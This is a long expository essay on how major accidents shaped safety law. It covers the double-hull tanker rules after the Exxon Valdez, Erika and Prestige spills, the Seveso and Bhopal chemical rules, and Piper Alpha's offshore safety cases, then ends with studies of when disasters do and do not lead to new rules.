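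Shipowners objected. Before the act passed, Shell, Elf, the Danish company A.P. Moller and others announced that their tankers would no longer call at American ports, except for an offshore terminal in Louisiana. Critics warned that careful owners would leave the trade to careless ones with less to lose.

### Section 4115

Section 4115 contains the double-hull rule, the text of which appears in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). The rule covers any vessel that carries oil in bulk as cargo in waters under American jurisdiction, out to 200 nautical miles. It applies to ships of every flag, which was essential because more than 90 per cent of the tankers calling at American ports were foreign.

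New ships had to comply almost at once. Any tanker ordered after 30 June 1990, or delivered in 1994 or later, needed a double hull to trade with the United States.

For existing ships, Congress set age limits that took effect in 1995. That year, single-hulled ships of 30,000 gross tons or more had to leave the American trade at age 28. The limit then fell by a year annually, to 23 in 2000. For ships between 5,000 and 30,000 gross tons, the limit fell from 40 in 1995 to 25 by 2005. A ship with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, could stay five years longer. After 1 January 2010, no single-hulled ship of 5,000 gross tons or more could operate in American waters at any age, and after 1 January 2015 the ban extended to ships with only a double bottom or double sides.

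The rule phased out single hulls slowly. The Exxon Valdez entered service in December 1986, and a ship of the same age and design could legally have kept unloading in American ports until December 2009, more than twenty years after the spill.

Tankers under 5,000 gross tons had until 2015 to comply, and could use another form of double containment if the government approved it. Until the same year, single-hulled tankers of any size could unload at a licensed deepwater port (the only one was in Louisiana) or pump their cargo into smaller ships in designated zones more than 60 miles offshore. The largest tankers already unloaded in these ways because they were too deep for most American harbours. The National Research Council concluded that this exemption, together with a concession in the international rules, had almost cancelled the age limits for large single-hulled tankers that could use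 it.

Congress also told the Coast Guard to issue rules within twelve months to make the remaining single-hulled ships safer in the meantime. The last of these rules came out in July 1996 and January 1997, about five years late.

### How a double hull works

On a single-hulled tanker, the hull is also the wall of the cargo tank, so any hole in it lets oil out. A double hull adds a second wall inside the first, with an empty space or a ballast tank between them. On a large tanker this space is up to two metres wide.

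In a grounding, the rock tears the outer hull and seawater fills the space between the two hulls. The ship settles lower in the water, but the oil stays in its tanks unless the rock reaches the inner hull. In a collision, the other ship's bow has to push through the space at the side before it reaches the cargo. A double hull works best at low speed, when the damage is less deep, and it cannot save the cargo of a ship that breaks in two.

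*A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014), by the American ocean and weather agency NOAA, describes an accident involving each kind of hull. In 2009 the double-hulled SKS Satilla hit a sunken oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which tore a huge hole in its side, but none of its 41 million gallons of crude oil escaped. The single-hulled Athos I spilled more than 263,000 gallons after hitting a lost anchor in the Delaware River in 2004.

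If something pierces a cargo tank from below, the amount of oil lost depends on the pressures of the oil and the sea at the hole. Suppose a loaded single-hulled tanker sits 20 metres deep in the water and has oil 26 metres deep in a tank that reaches the bottom plating. A cubic metre of seawater weighs about 1.025 tonnes, and a cubic metre of crude oil about 0.87. At the bottom, the oil pushes down with 26 × 0.87 = 22.6 tonnes per square metre, and the sea pushes up with 20 × 1.025 = 20.5. Oil therefore runs out until it is about 23.6 metres deep, when the two pressures balance. The tank has then lost about 9 per cent of its oil, and waves or a falling tide can draw out more. A hole in the side can be worse, because the water that enters sinks beneath the oil and pushes it out.

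This calculation suggests a different way to prevent spills, called hydrostatic loading. If the crew load the tank to less than 23.6 metres, the sea pushes harder than the oil, and water flows in through a hole in the bottom. The method needs no new steel, but the ship carries less cargo.

The mid-deck tanker applies the same principle to a new ship. It has double sides but a single bottom, and a horizontal deck divides each cargo tank into an upper and a lower half. In the example, the oil in the lower half would be 13 metres deep and push down with 11.3 tonnes per square metre, while the sea would push up with 20.5. If a rock opened the bottom, the incoming water would force oil up into other tanks.

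Some double hulls are also better than others. The National Research Council's committee analysed nineteen double-hull designs, including some whose cargo tanks ran the full width of the ship with no lengthwise wall. On average, ships without this wall would lose about twice as much oil in an accident as double-hulled ships with one. Four of them could also become unstable during loading or unloading, because liquid in a wide tank runs to the lower side and makes the ship lean further. These designs all complied with the rules of the time, which regulators had originally written for single hulls.

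### From American law to MARPOL

In November 1990, three months after Bush signed the act, the United States proposed to IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee that double hulls become the international standard. On 6 March 1992 the committee adopted two new MARPOL regulations, 13F for new tankers and 13G for existing ones. Two earlier conferences had rejected US proposals for double bottoms. This time the United States had already closed its ports to new single-hulled tankers, and by the National Research Council's count, about 40 per cent of the world's larger tankers called at a US port each year.

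The other governments departed from the American law by allowing mid-deck tankers as an alternative to double hulls in Regulation 13F. The United States had opposed this since July 1991. MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*, which two Coast Guard officials supplied in 1992, reports that nobody had yet built a mid-deck tanker and that the Americans wanted proof before IMO accepted the design. IMO commissioned a comparison, and its steering committee concluded that the two designs would spill equivalent total amounts of oil, but the American members would not endorse this conclusion.

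The disagreement was partly about what to measure. A double hull keeps all the oil in when the damage is shallow, so it suits the goal of having as many accidents as possible end without a spill. A mid-deck tanker has only one layer of steel at the bottom, but it limits how much oil escapes when the damage is deep. IMO's study compared total outflow, while the Coast Guard was planning a study that would also estimate the chance of no spill. Engineers could calculate both figures, but governments had to decide which mattered more.

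In December 1992 the Coast Guard advised Congress to allow only double hulls on new ships, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*. A mid-deck tanker ordered after that would have been legal under MARPOL but unable to use ordinary American ports, so in practice the American rule set the standard for new ships.

The table compares OPA 90 with MARPOL as IMO amended it in 1992.

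| | OPA 90, section 4115 | MARPOL regulations 13F and 13G |
|---|---|---|
| New ships covered | All tank vessels in US waters | Tankers of 600 dwt or more, with a full double hull or equivalent from 5,000 dwt |
| Start date for new ships | Ordered after 30 June 1990 or delivered from 1994 | Ordered from 6 July 1993 or delivered from 6 July 1996 |
| Other designs | None for ships of 5,000 gross tons or more | Mid-deck, and others that IMO approves |
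| Existing ships covered | All tank vessels in US waters | Crude oil tankers from 20,000 dwt and product tankers from 30,000 dwt |
| Age limit for single hulls | 23 to 25 years once the timetable is complete | 25 years for older designs, or 30 with protective spaces or hydrostatic loading; 30 years for newer designs |
| Final date | 2010, or 2015 for the exceptions | None stated |

The American rule was stricter than the international one for most ships, but the international rule would have required double hulls sooner on about 40 older and smaller American tankers.

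Only the United States reserved its position on the new regulations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992). Under tacit acceptance, the other governments did not have to give explicit approval, and the regulations took effect on 6 July 1993. Intertanko, the independent tanker owners' association, had campaigned for two years to keep other designs legal, and the industry had feared age limits of 22 to 24 years. Intertanko said it was "very satisfied" with the outcome. Its managing director added that accidents happened because people did not comply with the existing rules, rather than because more rules were needed.

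IMO gave owners so much time because shipyards could not replace or convert the whole fleet at once without disrupting world trade.

### Erika and Prestige

OPA 90 kept old single-hulled tankers out of American ports but could not force their owners to scrap them, so the ships could go on carrying oil elsewhere, including to Europe.

The Erika, a single-hulled tanker registered in Malta, broke in two in a storm off Brittany on 12 December 1999. Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO plans to speed single-hulls' phase out; VLCCs hit hard* (2000) puts the spill at between 10,000 and 18,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The European Commission responded by proposing its own timetable for removing single-hulled tankers from European ports, with final dates of 2005, 2010 and 2015 for three classes of ship. Faced with the possibility of a separate European regime, IMO moved quickly and in April 2001 agreed on later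 dates than the Commission had wanted. The European Union also accepted weaker limits.

IMO's web page lists September 2003 as the date these changes took effect, but this appears to be a mistake. A 2001 report by edie gave September 2002, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2172/2004* (2004) gives the same month for a related decision from the same meeting.

The new timetable had barely come into force when the Prestige, a 26-year-old single-hulled tanker carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, sank off Galicia in November 2002. The oil polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. Steamship Mutual (2003), a shipowners' insurer, reported that Spain had banned single-hulled tankers with such cargoes. The fifteen EU members asked IMO for earlier dates in April 2003, but did not wait for an answer before adopting *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003) in July. It banned single-hulled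 tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from EU ports and brought the final dates forward. It also called for the Commission to be given a mandate to negotiate the same rules at IMO.

The regulation took effect on 21 October 2003. Two days later IMO's secretary-general, William O'Neil, criticised the EU for acting alone when IMO had already agreed to hold a special meeting on the subject, according to Maritime Reporter's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003). At that meeting, in December, IMO adopted most of what the EU wanted. Japan agreed in principle but warned that an immediate ban on heavy oil in single-hulled ships would cause serious problems for some countries, and the final text contained several exemptions.

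| Single-hulled tankers | 1992 rule | After Erika (2001) | After Prestige (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, without protectively placed ballast tanks | 25 years old, or 30 with modifications | By 2007 | By 2005 |
| Large, with protectively placed ballast tanks | 30 years old | By 2015 | By 2010 |
| Smaller, from 5,000 dwt | Not covered | By 2015 | By 2010 |

After 2010, a flag state could let some of its ships keep trading until 2015 or until they were 25 years old, whichever came first, if they passed a structural survey or had a double bottom or double sides. Port states could refuse to admit many of these ships. These changes brought the main international deadline into line with the one Congress had set in 1990.

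For the two classes of large tanker, the phase-out dates set in 2003 were those the Commission had proposed after the Erika. The Prestige therefore gave European governments a second chance to win an argument they had lost two years earlier. IMO's next secretary-general, Efthimios Mitropoulos, made a similar point in an interview for the trade-fair company Hamburg Messe, which MarineLink published. He said MARPOL already contained the principle of phasing out single hulls before the Prestige sank.

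### What the spills changed

The timing of OPA 90 is hard to explain without the Exxon Valdez. Liability bills had been failing since the 1970s, but one passed without opposition seventeen months after the spill. The smaller spills of 1989 and 1990 helped, though they would probably have attracted much less attention had the Exxon Valdez not come first. The 2001 and 2003 changes to the timetable are also hard to explain without the spills that preceded them, since governments had otherwise been content to leave it alone.

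Parts of OPA 90 closely match the causes of the accident. Federal investigators blamed a tired and overworked third mate, a captain impaired by alcohol, the shipping company, poor traffic monitoring and inadequate pilotage. The act has provisions on crewing, alcohol and drugs, vessel traffic services and pilots. The double-hull rule was a response to the harm, since a double hull would not have kept the ship off the reef. It rests on the reasonable assumption that some ships will always run aground.

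The later rule changes were less well matched to the accidents that prompted them. Investigators attributed the loss of the Erika to age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys. A second hull fixes none of these problems, though retiring old ships and inspecting the rest more strictly does help. The inquiry into the loss of the Prestige was still under way when the EU members proposed new dates for retiring single-hulled tankers. According to an IMO committee report, the Prestige was already due to leave service on 1 March 2005. The new international deadline for ships of its age was 5 April 2005, so it would not have retired the ship any sooner. But the ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hulled tankers would have prevented its last voyage if the ban had been in force.

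Much of OPA 90's content predated the Exxon Valdez spill. The double-hull requirement for new tankers came from the 1977 Senate bill. The fund came from that year's liability bills, though OPA 90 gave it a larger sum and a higher levy. The power to apply American standards to foreign tankers dated from 1972.

The most important new element of OPA 90 was its treatment of existing ships. The 1973 conference had rejected rebuilding old tankers as too expensive, and the 1977 Senate bill would have required double hulls only on new ones. OPA 90 gave every single-hulled tanker a date after which it could no longer use ordinary American ports. Congress also went well beyond the earlier bills on liability and was now prepared to act before other governments had agreed. The spill therefore determined when the law passed and how strict it was, but most of its ideas were already more than ten years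 old.

Larger spills had not led to a double-hull rule. The Amoco Cadiz spilled about six times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez, but it led to more inspections instead. One probable reason is that a port state that can act alone is most likely to do so when the damage is on its own coast. The Argo Merchant's oil had drifted away from the American shore, and the Amoco Cadiz had polluted France. Europe did not threaten to close its ports to single-hulled tankers until after the Erika spill.

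The age of the fleet may have mattered too. In 1978 there were far too many tankers, and owners were still paying for ships they had ordered during the boom of the mid-1970s. By the end of 1990 those ships were nearing the age at which owners normally replaced them, and shipyards had orders for 38 million dwt of new tankers, the most since 1976. A double-hull rule for new ships was therefore easier for owners to accept, and it would change the fleet much faster than it could have in 1978.

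## Seveso, Bhopal and Piper Alpha: the pattern in industry

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the United States could influence how foreign owners built tankers by threatening to close its ports to them. A government has no such power over a foreign chemical plant, because the plant never enters its territory. Safety rules for heavy industry are therefore mostly national, and lawmakers respond to a foreign accident mainly when they fear a similar one at home. Three accidents shaped much of the modern law: the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea.

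### Seveso and the directive of 1982

The accident happened on Saturday 10 July 1976 at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, ranks it among Europe's most serious environmental accidents. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche and made trichlorophenol, which other factories turned into disinfectants and weedkillers. That morning the workers had stopped a batch partway through and gone home for the weekend. The mixture slowly heated up, which turned part of it into TCDD, the most poisonous of the dioxins, until a safety disc burst and released a cloud over the neighbouring town of Seveso.

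Nobody died at the time. The safety writer Molé reports 193 cases of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. Thousands of animals died, and the authorities slaughtered many more. They began evacuating the worst-affected area only after sixteen days. Local officials had not known that the plant could produce dioxin, and the company took more than a week to tell them that it had. In 1978 an Italian parliamentary commission criticised the company and the weakness of public inspection.

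The European Commission proposed a law in July 1979, and ministers adopted it on 24 June 1982, according to EU Monitor's *Major accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1979). The law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), covers chemical plants, refineries, gas works, incinerators and some metal works, but leaves out nuclear and military sites, mines and explosives factories.

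Any plant that uses dangerous substances in these processes must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. It must also be able to prove to inspectors that it has identified its hazards and trained its workers. Plants that hold more than a threshold quantity of a substance must send the authorities a detailed notification of what is on the site, how the process works, how a major accident could happen and what the emergency plan is. A list of 178 entries sets the thresholds, which range from 1 kg for TCDD to 50,000 tonnes for highly flammable liquids, with chlorine at 50 tonnes.

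The directive also requires governments to ensure that people living near these larger plants are told "in an appropriate manner" about the safety measures and what to do in an accident. This wording let each country decide how much to tell them.

Several provisions match what went wrong at ICMESA. The notification must cover by-products as well as products and describe what the substances could turn into under foreseeable abnormal conditions. After an accident, the manufacturer must alert the authorities immediately and give them the data they need to assess the effects.

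The directive also had influences other than Seveso. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, in eastern England, had killed 28 people in 1974, and a British government committee was already working on a notification scheme when the Seveso reactor overheated. The directive's preamble refers to earlier accidents without naming any. IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), a guide from a European environmental policy institute, says the Italian accident prompted the Community to legislate. This is probably right about the timing, but some of the ideas in the directive were older.

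National laws had to be in place by January 1984. Existing plants had to send a short declaration a year later, but the full information was not due until 8 July 1989, almost thirteen years after the accident.

### How later accidents widened the directive

On 1 November 1986 a Sandoz warehouse near Basel caught fire. Water from the firefighters' hoses washed mercury and pesticides into the Rhine, which killed about half a million fish. The European Commission's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements* names this fire and the Bhopal gas leak as the background to amendments to the Seveso Directive in 1987 and 1988, which mainly extended the rules on storage. The original directive had applied to separate warehouses only if they held one of nine substances or groups of substances, such as chlorine or ammonia.

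In 1996, ministers replaced the whole text with Seveso II, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996). It dropped the list of industrial processes, and since then the quantity of dangerous substances on a site has determined which rules apply. According to the European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (1996), every site covered must have a written policy for preventing major accidents, and those with the largest quantities must also produce a safety report.

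Three more accidents followed in less than two years. In January 2000 a dam at Baia Mare in Romania released water contaminated with cyanide into rivers that feed the Danube. That May a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede and killed 22 people. In September 2001 an ammonium nitrate explosion in Toulouse killed about 30. According to EU Monitor, the Commission cited the first two accidents when it proposed to widen the directive. It also considered whether Toulouse called for further changes. The resulting 2003 amendment extended the directive to some mine-waste processing and tightened the rules on fireworks and ammonium nitrate.

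These revisions are good evidence that disasters influence what rules cover, since lawmakers kept adding the kind of site or substance involved in the latest accident. The current version, Seveso III, is an exception. A review begun in 2008 found the previous directive fit for purpose, and the European Commission proposed only limited amendments. The EU replaced that directive in 2012 mainly because its system for classifying chemicals had changed. Seveso III now covers more than 11,000 installations, according to the European Commission's *Seveso report* (2025).

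### Bhopal and the American law of 1986

Late on 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, central India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a volatile liquid that reacts violently with water. The contents heated up, rising pressure opened a relief valve, and poisonous gas spread through the crowded neighbourhoods beside the plant.

The plant had equipment to prevent or limit such a release, but none of it worked that night. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration months earlier. The flare tower, which could have burned off some of the gas, was out of service for repairs. The scrubber, meant to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda, could not have handled so much of it.

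The European Commission puts the number of deaths at Bhopal at more than 2,500. The Indian government later recognised more than 5,000, and some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. Hundreds of thousands of people were injured.

India never completed a public inquiry like those into the Titanic and the Herald of Free Enterprise. The state government appointed a judge to lead one but shut it down a year later, before he could report. Government scientists published a technical study in December 1985. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the plant's operator, ran its own investigation and blamed sabotage. The two sides still disagree about how the water got in. A Union Carbide team had reported serious hazards at the plant in 1982, and a local journalist had warned that year that it could cause a disaster.

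Less than two years after the leak, on 17 October 1986, President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of a larger law on cleaning up toxic waste. The act requires states to set up local committees that plan for chemical emergencies. A plant must take part in this planning if it holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance, which for methyl isocyanate is 500 pounds, and must report any serious leak immediately. Companies must also tell local officials and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they store. Many factories must publish an annual account of the toxic chemicals they release, including in normal operation.

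Bhopal led to an American law partly because Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, so Americans could see the disaster as a warning about a plant in their own country. On 11 August 1985 a different toxic chemical leaked from the Institute plant, and about 135 people went to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak made it harder to argue that such accidents happened only in poorer countries.

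Much of the proposal was also ready. New Jersey passed a right-to-know law in 1983, and the federal government issued a rule that year on informing workers about chemical hazards. Congress also had to renew its toxic-waste programme, so supporters could attach the new rules to a bill that was likely to pass. In what Kingdon would call a policy window, Bhopal drew attention to a problem for which activists and state governments had already developed most of the ideas. It is hard to say whether Bhopal would have been enough without the leak at Institute.

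The act required plants to disclose their hazards but not to reduce them. Disclosure was cheaper for industry than new equipment, which probably made the law easier to pass. No broad federal rule required companies to analyse and control the hazards of their processes until 1992, three years after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers.

European regulators had identified the danger of methyl isocyanate before the Bhopal disaster. The 1982 directive listed the chemical with a threshold of one tonne, so a European plant with a tank like the one at Bhopal would have had to send the authorities a full notification. Later versions of the directive, though, cut the threshold to 150 kg.

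### What changed in India

India's first law after Bhopal dealt with compensation. Passed in 1985, it gave the government the sole right to represent the victims. In 1989 the government settled with Union Carbide for $470 million, which many survivors considered far too little.

The Environment (Protection) Act of May 1986 gave the central government broad powers over pollution and hazardous substances. In 1987 Parliament amended the Factories Act to regulate where hazardous plants could be built and to make their owners disclose the dangers to workers and neighbours. Rules issued in 1989 required safety reports, emergency plans and information for the public, much as the European directive did.

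Another gas leak, from a factory in Delhi in December 1985, led India's Supreme Court to rule that a company running a hazardous business must compensate anyone it harms, even if it took every reasonable care. The leak happened in the capital a year after Bhopal, when judges and the public were already worried about chemical plants.

India adopted many new rules in response to Bhopal, but enforcement remained weak. In May 2020, styrene gas leaked from a plastics plant in Visakhapatnam and killed at least 12 people. The plant had operated for years without the legally required environmental clearance.

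### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That night the other pump failed, and the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the first one. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, about 30 kg of condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, leaked before the explosion.

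The first explosion started an oil fire, and the heat then burst the large gas pipelines connected to the platform. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had set them to manual control, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire. The flames rose about 200 metres. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). Many died in the accommodation block while waiting for instructions to leave.

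The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry a week later. He sat for 180 days. The government published his report on 12 November 1990, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised it for the Commons (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that the underlying causes were poor communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the crew had not trained properly for a major emergency. Official inspections had found individual faults but had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety.

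Occidental used written permits to tell each shift on Piper Alpha which equipment was under repair. This system contributed to a worker's death in 1987, and the government prosecuted Occidental over it. The company was fined, but the system still did not work properly, and it failed again in the disaster.

Cullen's main proposals were also not entirely new. In 1980 a committee under the engineer J. H. Burgoyne had recommended that offshore rules set goals rather than prescribe equipment, and that one agency oversee them. The opposition's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, told the Commons that the government had done almost nothing about this in eight years. He said that at the time of the disaster the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the government had followed the committee's majority in leaving safety with his department,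 and that it had since increased the number of inspectors.

The industry accepted much of the new approach. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the British operators' association had suggested formal safety assessments and a single regulator to the inquiry. The government accepted all 106 recommendations on the day it published the report. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

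### How a safety case works

A safety case is a document in which an operator argues, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to run. The regulator must accept it before work can begin. Under the older British system, which Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes, inspectors checked every installation against the same fixed rules. An operator could follow them all and still overlook a danger they did not mention. A safety case requires the operator to look for such dangers itself.

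The current British law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator must show in a safety case that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each one is, and taken suitable measures to control it. It must also show that its management system works and that independent auditors check it. Outside experts examine the equipment on which safety depends. The operator of a new production platform must normally submit the safety case at least six months before starting work.

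Many safety cases use quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill. Suppose a compressor has one serious gas leak every 10 years, 1 leak in 20 catches fire, and 1 fire in 5 reaches the accommodation and kills 50 people. The chance of such a disaster is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/5, or 1 in 1,000 per year. Multiplying this by 50 deaths gives an average of 0.05 deaths per year. A fire wall that stopped nine in ten of these fires would reduce the average to 0.005. Under British law, the operator must build the wall unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

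Risk calculations depend on figures that engineers may not know well, especially for rare accidents. They can also leave out a sequence of events that nobody has thought of. Some managers surveyed for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) doubted that the calculations were worth the effort, though most found them useful for ranking risks and deciding where to spend money.

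The regulator, HSE, challenged the safety cases that operators submitted. By the end of March 1995, it had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and 575 more that might have led to rejection. Some operators installed new equipment or improved the fire protection on escape routes as a result. HSE estimated the industry's cost of complying with the regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

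Companies also resisted some of the changes. Cullen wanted every platform to have a temporary safe refuge, where people could survive a fire while waiting to escape. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (1993), by a Glasgow University professor, described how operators soon challenged this and other key recommendations. Drilling companies told HSE's researchers that the rules were a response to an explosion on a production platform and had little relevance to their work.

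A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. A later review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) asked whether offshore safety cases were still relevant and how to improve them.

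The safety case predates Piper Alpha. In 1984 Britain implemented the Seveso directive through regulations that required the most hazardous onshore plants to write safety reports. According to Mansfield (1992), Cullen wanted the offshore version to broadly follow these regulations. A rule that Europe adopted after a dioxin leak in Italy became a model for oil platforms, but only after 167 people had died on one. Piper Alpha mainly explains why Britain extended the idea offshore when it did.

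Once the system was in place, regulators could apply it to young industries without waiting for a major accident. Britain extended safety cases to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production from 6 April 2026, as HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains.

### National laws and shipping treaties

A national government can usually act faster than a treaty body because it needs no other country's consent. The table compares the three industrial accidents with two of the shipping accidents.

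| Accident | Main rule | Time to adoption | Time to last main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso, 1976 | European directive, 1982 | 6 years | 13 years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | US right-to-know act, 1986 | 22 months | Just under 4 years, for local emergency plans |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | UK safety case regulations, 1992 | Over 4 years | Over 7 years |
| Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987 | SOLAS amendments on safety management, 1994 | 7 years | 11 years, for passenger ships |
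| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 17 months | Almost 26 years |

The Herald of Free Enterprise and Piper Alpha make the fairest comparison. The accidents happened sixteen months apart, British judges investigated both, and each led to rules on how companies manage safety. Britain had to persuade other governments at the IMO after the Herald accident but could legislate alone after Piper Alpha, and the Piper Alpha rules were adopted about three years faster and took effect about four years faster. Britain could also take smaller steps offshore in the meantime, such as requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989.

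How quickly a rule takes effect also depends on what it requires. The American right-to-know act took effect quickly because it mostly required companies to supply information. The double-hull rule was national too, but it took decades to apply fully because owners had to replace their ships. The Seveso directive was almost as slow as a treaty because every member state had to agree to it and then change its own law.

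A national or regional rule stops at the border. Switzerland was not a member of the European Community, so the directive would not have applied to the Basel warehouse even if it had covered the chemicals inside. The pollution still flowed down the Rhine into France, Germany and the Netherlands.

Companies sometimes apply one country's rules abroad voluntarily. In HSE's survey, 15 of 16 oil companies said the British regulations had benefited their operations overseas, and three large ones said they used safety cases worldwide. Other governments were slower to follow. The EU adopted a directive on offshore safety only in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and 25 years after Piper Alpha.

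## Disasters without new rules, and new rules without disasters

The Titanic, the Exxon Valdez and Piper Alpha each led to new rules, but these cases alone cannot show how often disasters lead to tighter rules. To find out, a researcher would also have to count the disasters that changed little, the rules that came without a disaster, and the long periods with neither.

### Four combinations

Suppose a historian divides the records of several industries into 100 five-year periods. Twenty periods begin with a disaster, and the rules tighten in ten of them. The other eighty have no disaster, and the rules tighten in forty. The historian could cite ten real cases of a disaster followed by tighter rules. But the rules tightened half the time with or without a disaster, so there is no sign that disasters made a difference. If the rules had tightened in only four of the eighty periods without a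 disaster, the same ten cases would suggest a strong effect.

All four combinations have real examples.

| | Rules tightened | Rules changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Titanic, 1912; Exxon Valdez, 1989; Long Beach earthquake, 1933 | Doña Paz, 1987, and General Slocum, 1904 (international rules); most American hurricanes |
| No single disaster | US Acid Rain Program, 1990; new distress radio system for ships, 1988 | British offshore platforms, 1980 to 1988 |

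Quiet periods without new rules are the hardest to document, because few people write about them. One exception is the eight years between the Burgoyne committee's report on British offshore safety and the Piper Alpha disaster.

Balleisen and colleagues give the Acid Rain Program, which cut sulphur emissions from American power stations, as an example of new regulation without a disaster. They also suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant new regulation. Even these examples are debatable, since Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency after Katrina.

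How a case is classified can depend on how long after the disaster new rules still count as a response to it. The British ship Derbyshire sank in 1980, and IMO adopted special rules for ships of its type in 1997. The sinking would count as a disaster that led to new rules with a cut-off of twenty years, but not with a cut-off of five.

Some rules followed a dramatic event other than a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) includes journalism among the events that scholars credit with leading to new laws. For example, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants, *The Jungle*, made it easier to pass the American food and drug law of 1906.

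### What the systematic studies found

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The Exxon Valdez spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress, while the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. The harm at Three Mile Island was hard to see, and politicians were already divided over nuclear power. The accident's results look larger if one counts regulation as well as legislation, because the federal nuclear regulator ordered many changes to plants and training without needing a new law.

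Earthquakes and hurricanes make a better comparison, because both destroy buildings and dominate the news. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, matched these disasters with the laws that followed. California tightened its rules on school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 and on hospitals after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, and acted again after earthquakes in 1989 and 1994. Among hurricanes, only Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, had a similar influence on state policy. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but did not create an equivalent for wind until 2004.

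Birkland's main explanation is that experts had organised around earthquakes but not around hurricanes. Seismologists founded a professional society after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, and engineers later joined them in pressing for better buildings. Witnesses before Congress talked about the national earthquake programme even when no particular earthquake was under discussion, whereas witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief money.

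Birkland acknowledges that the two hazards differ in other ways too. Earthquakes come without warning and strike the same places repeatedly. Stronger buildings can reduce earthquake damage, while protection against hurricanes relies more on unpopular limits on where people may build. A comparison of two hazards cannot separate these explanations. Some of the matches between events and laws are also loose, such as the one between the 1977 programme and an Alaskan earthquake thirteen years earlier.

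*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) presents ten detailed case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors wanted to know how rules change after a crisis, so they mostly chose crises that had led to some change. The book therefore cannot show how often a crisis leads to new rules, but it can help explain why some responses change the rules more than others.

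*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), an early summary of the project, lists several factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. Significant change is more likely if the government has already invested in a reform that others had blocked, if the harm is severe and has clear villains and victims, and if people believe the same thing could happen to them. A persuasive account of the crisis and a series of similar events also help. The process often takes a decade or more. Balleisen suggested that the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster might have been limited or cosmetic.

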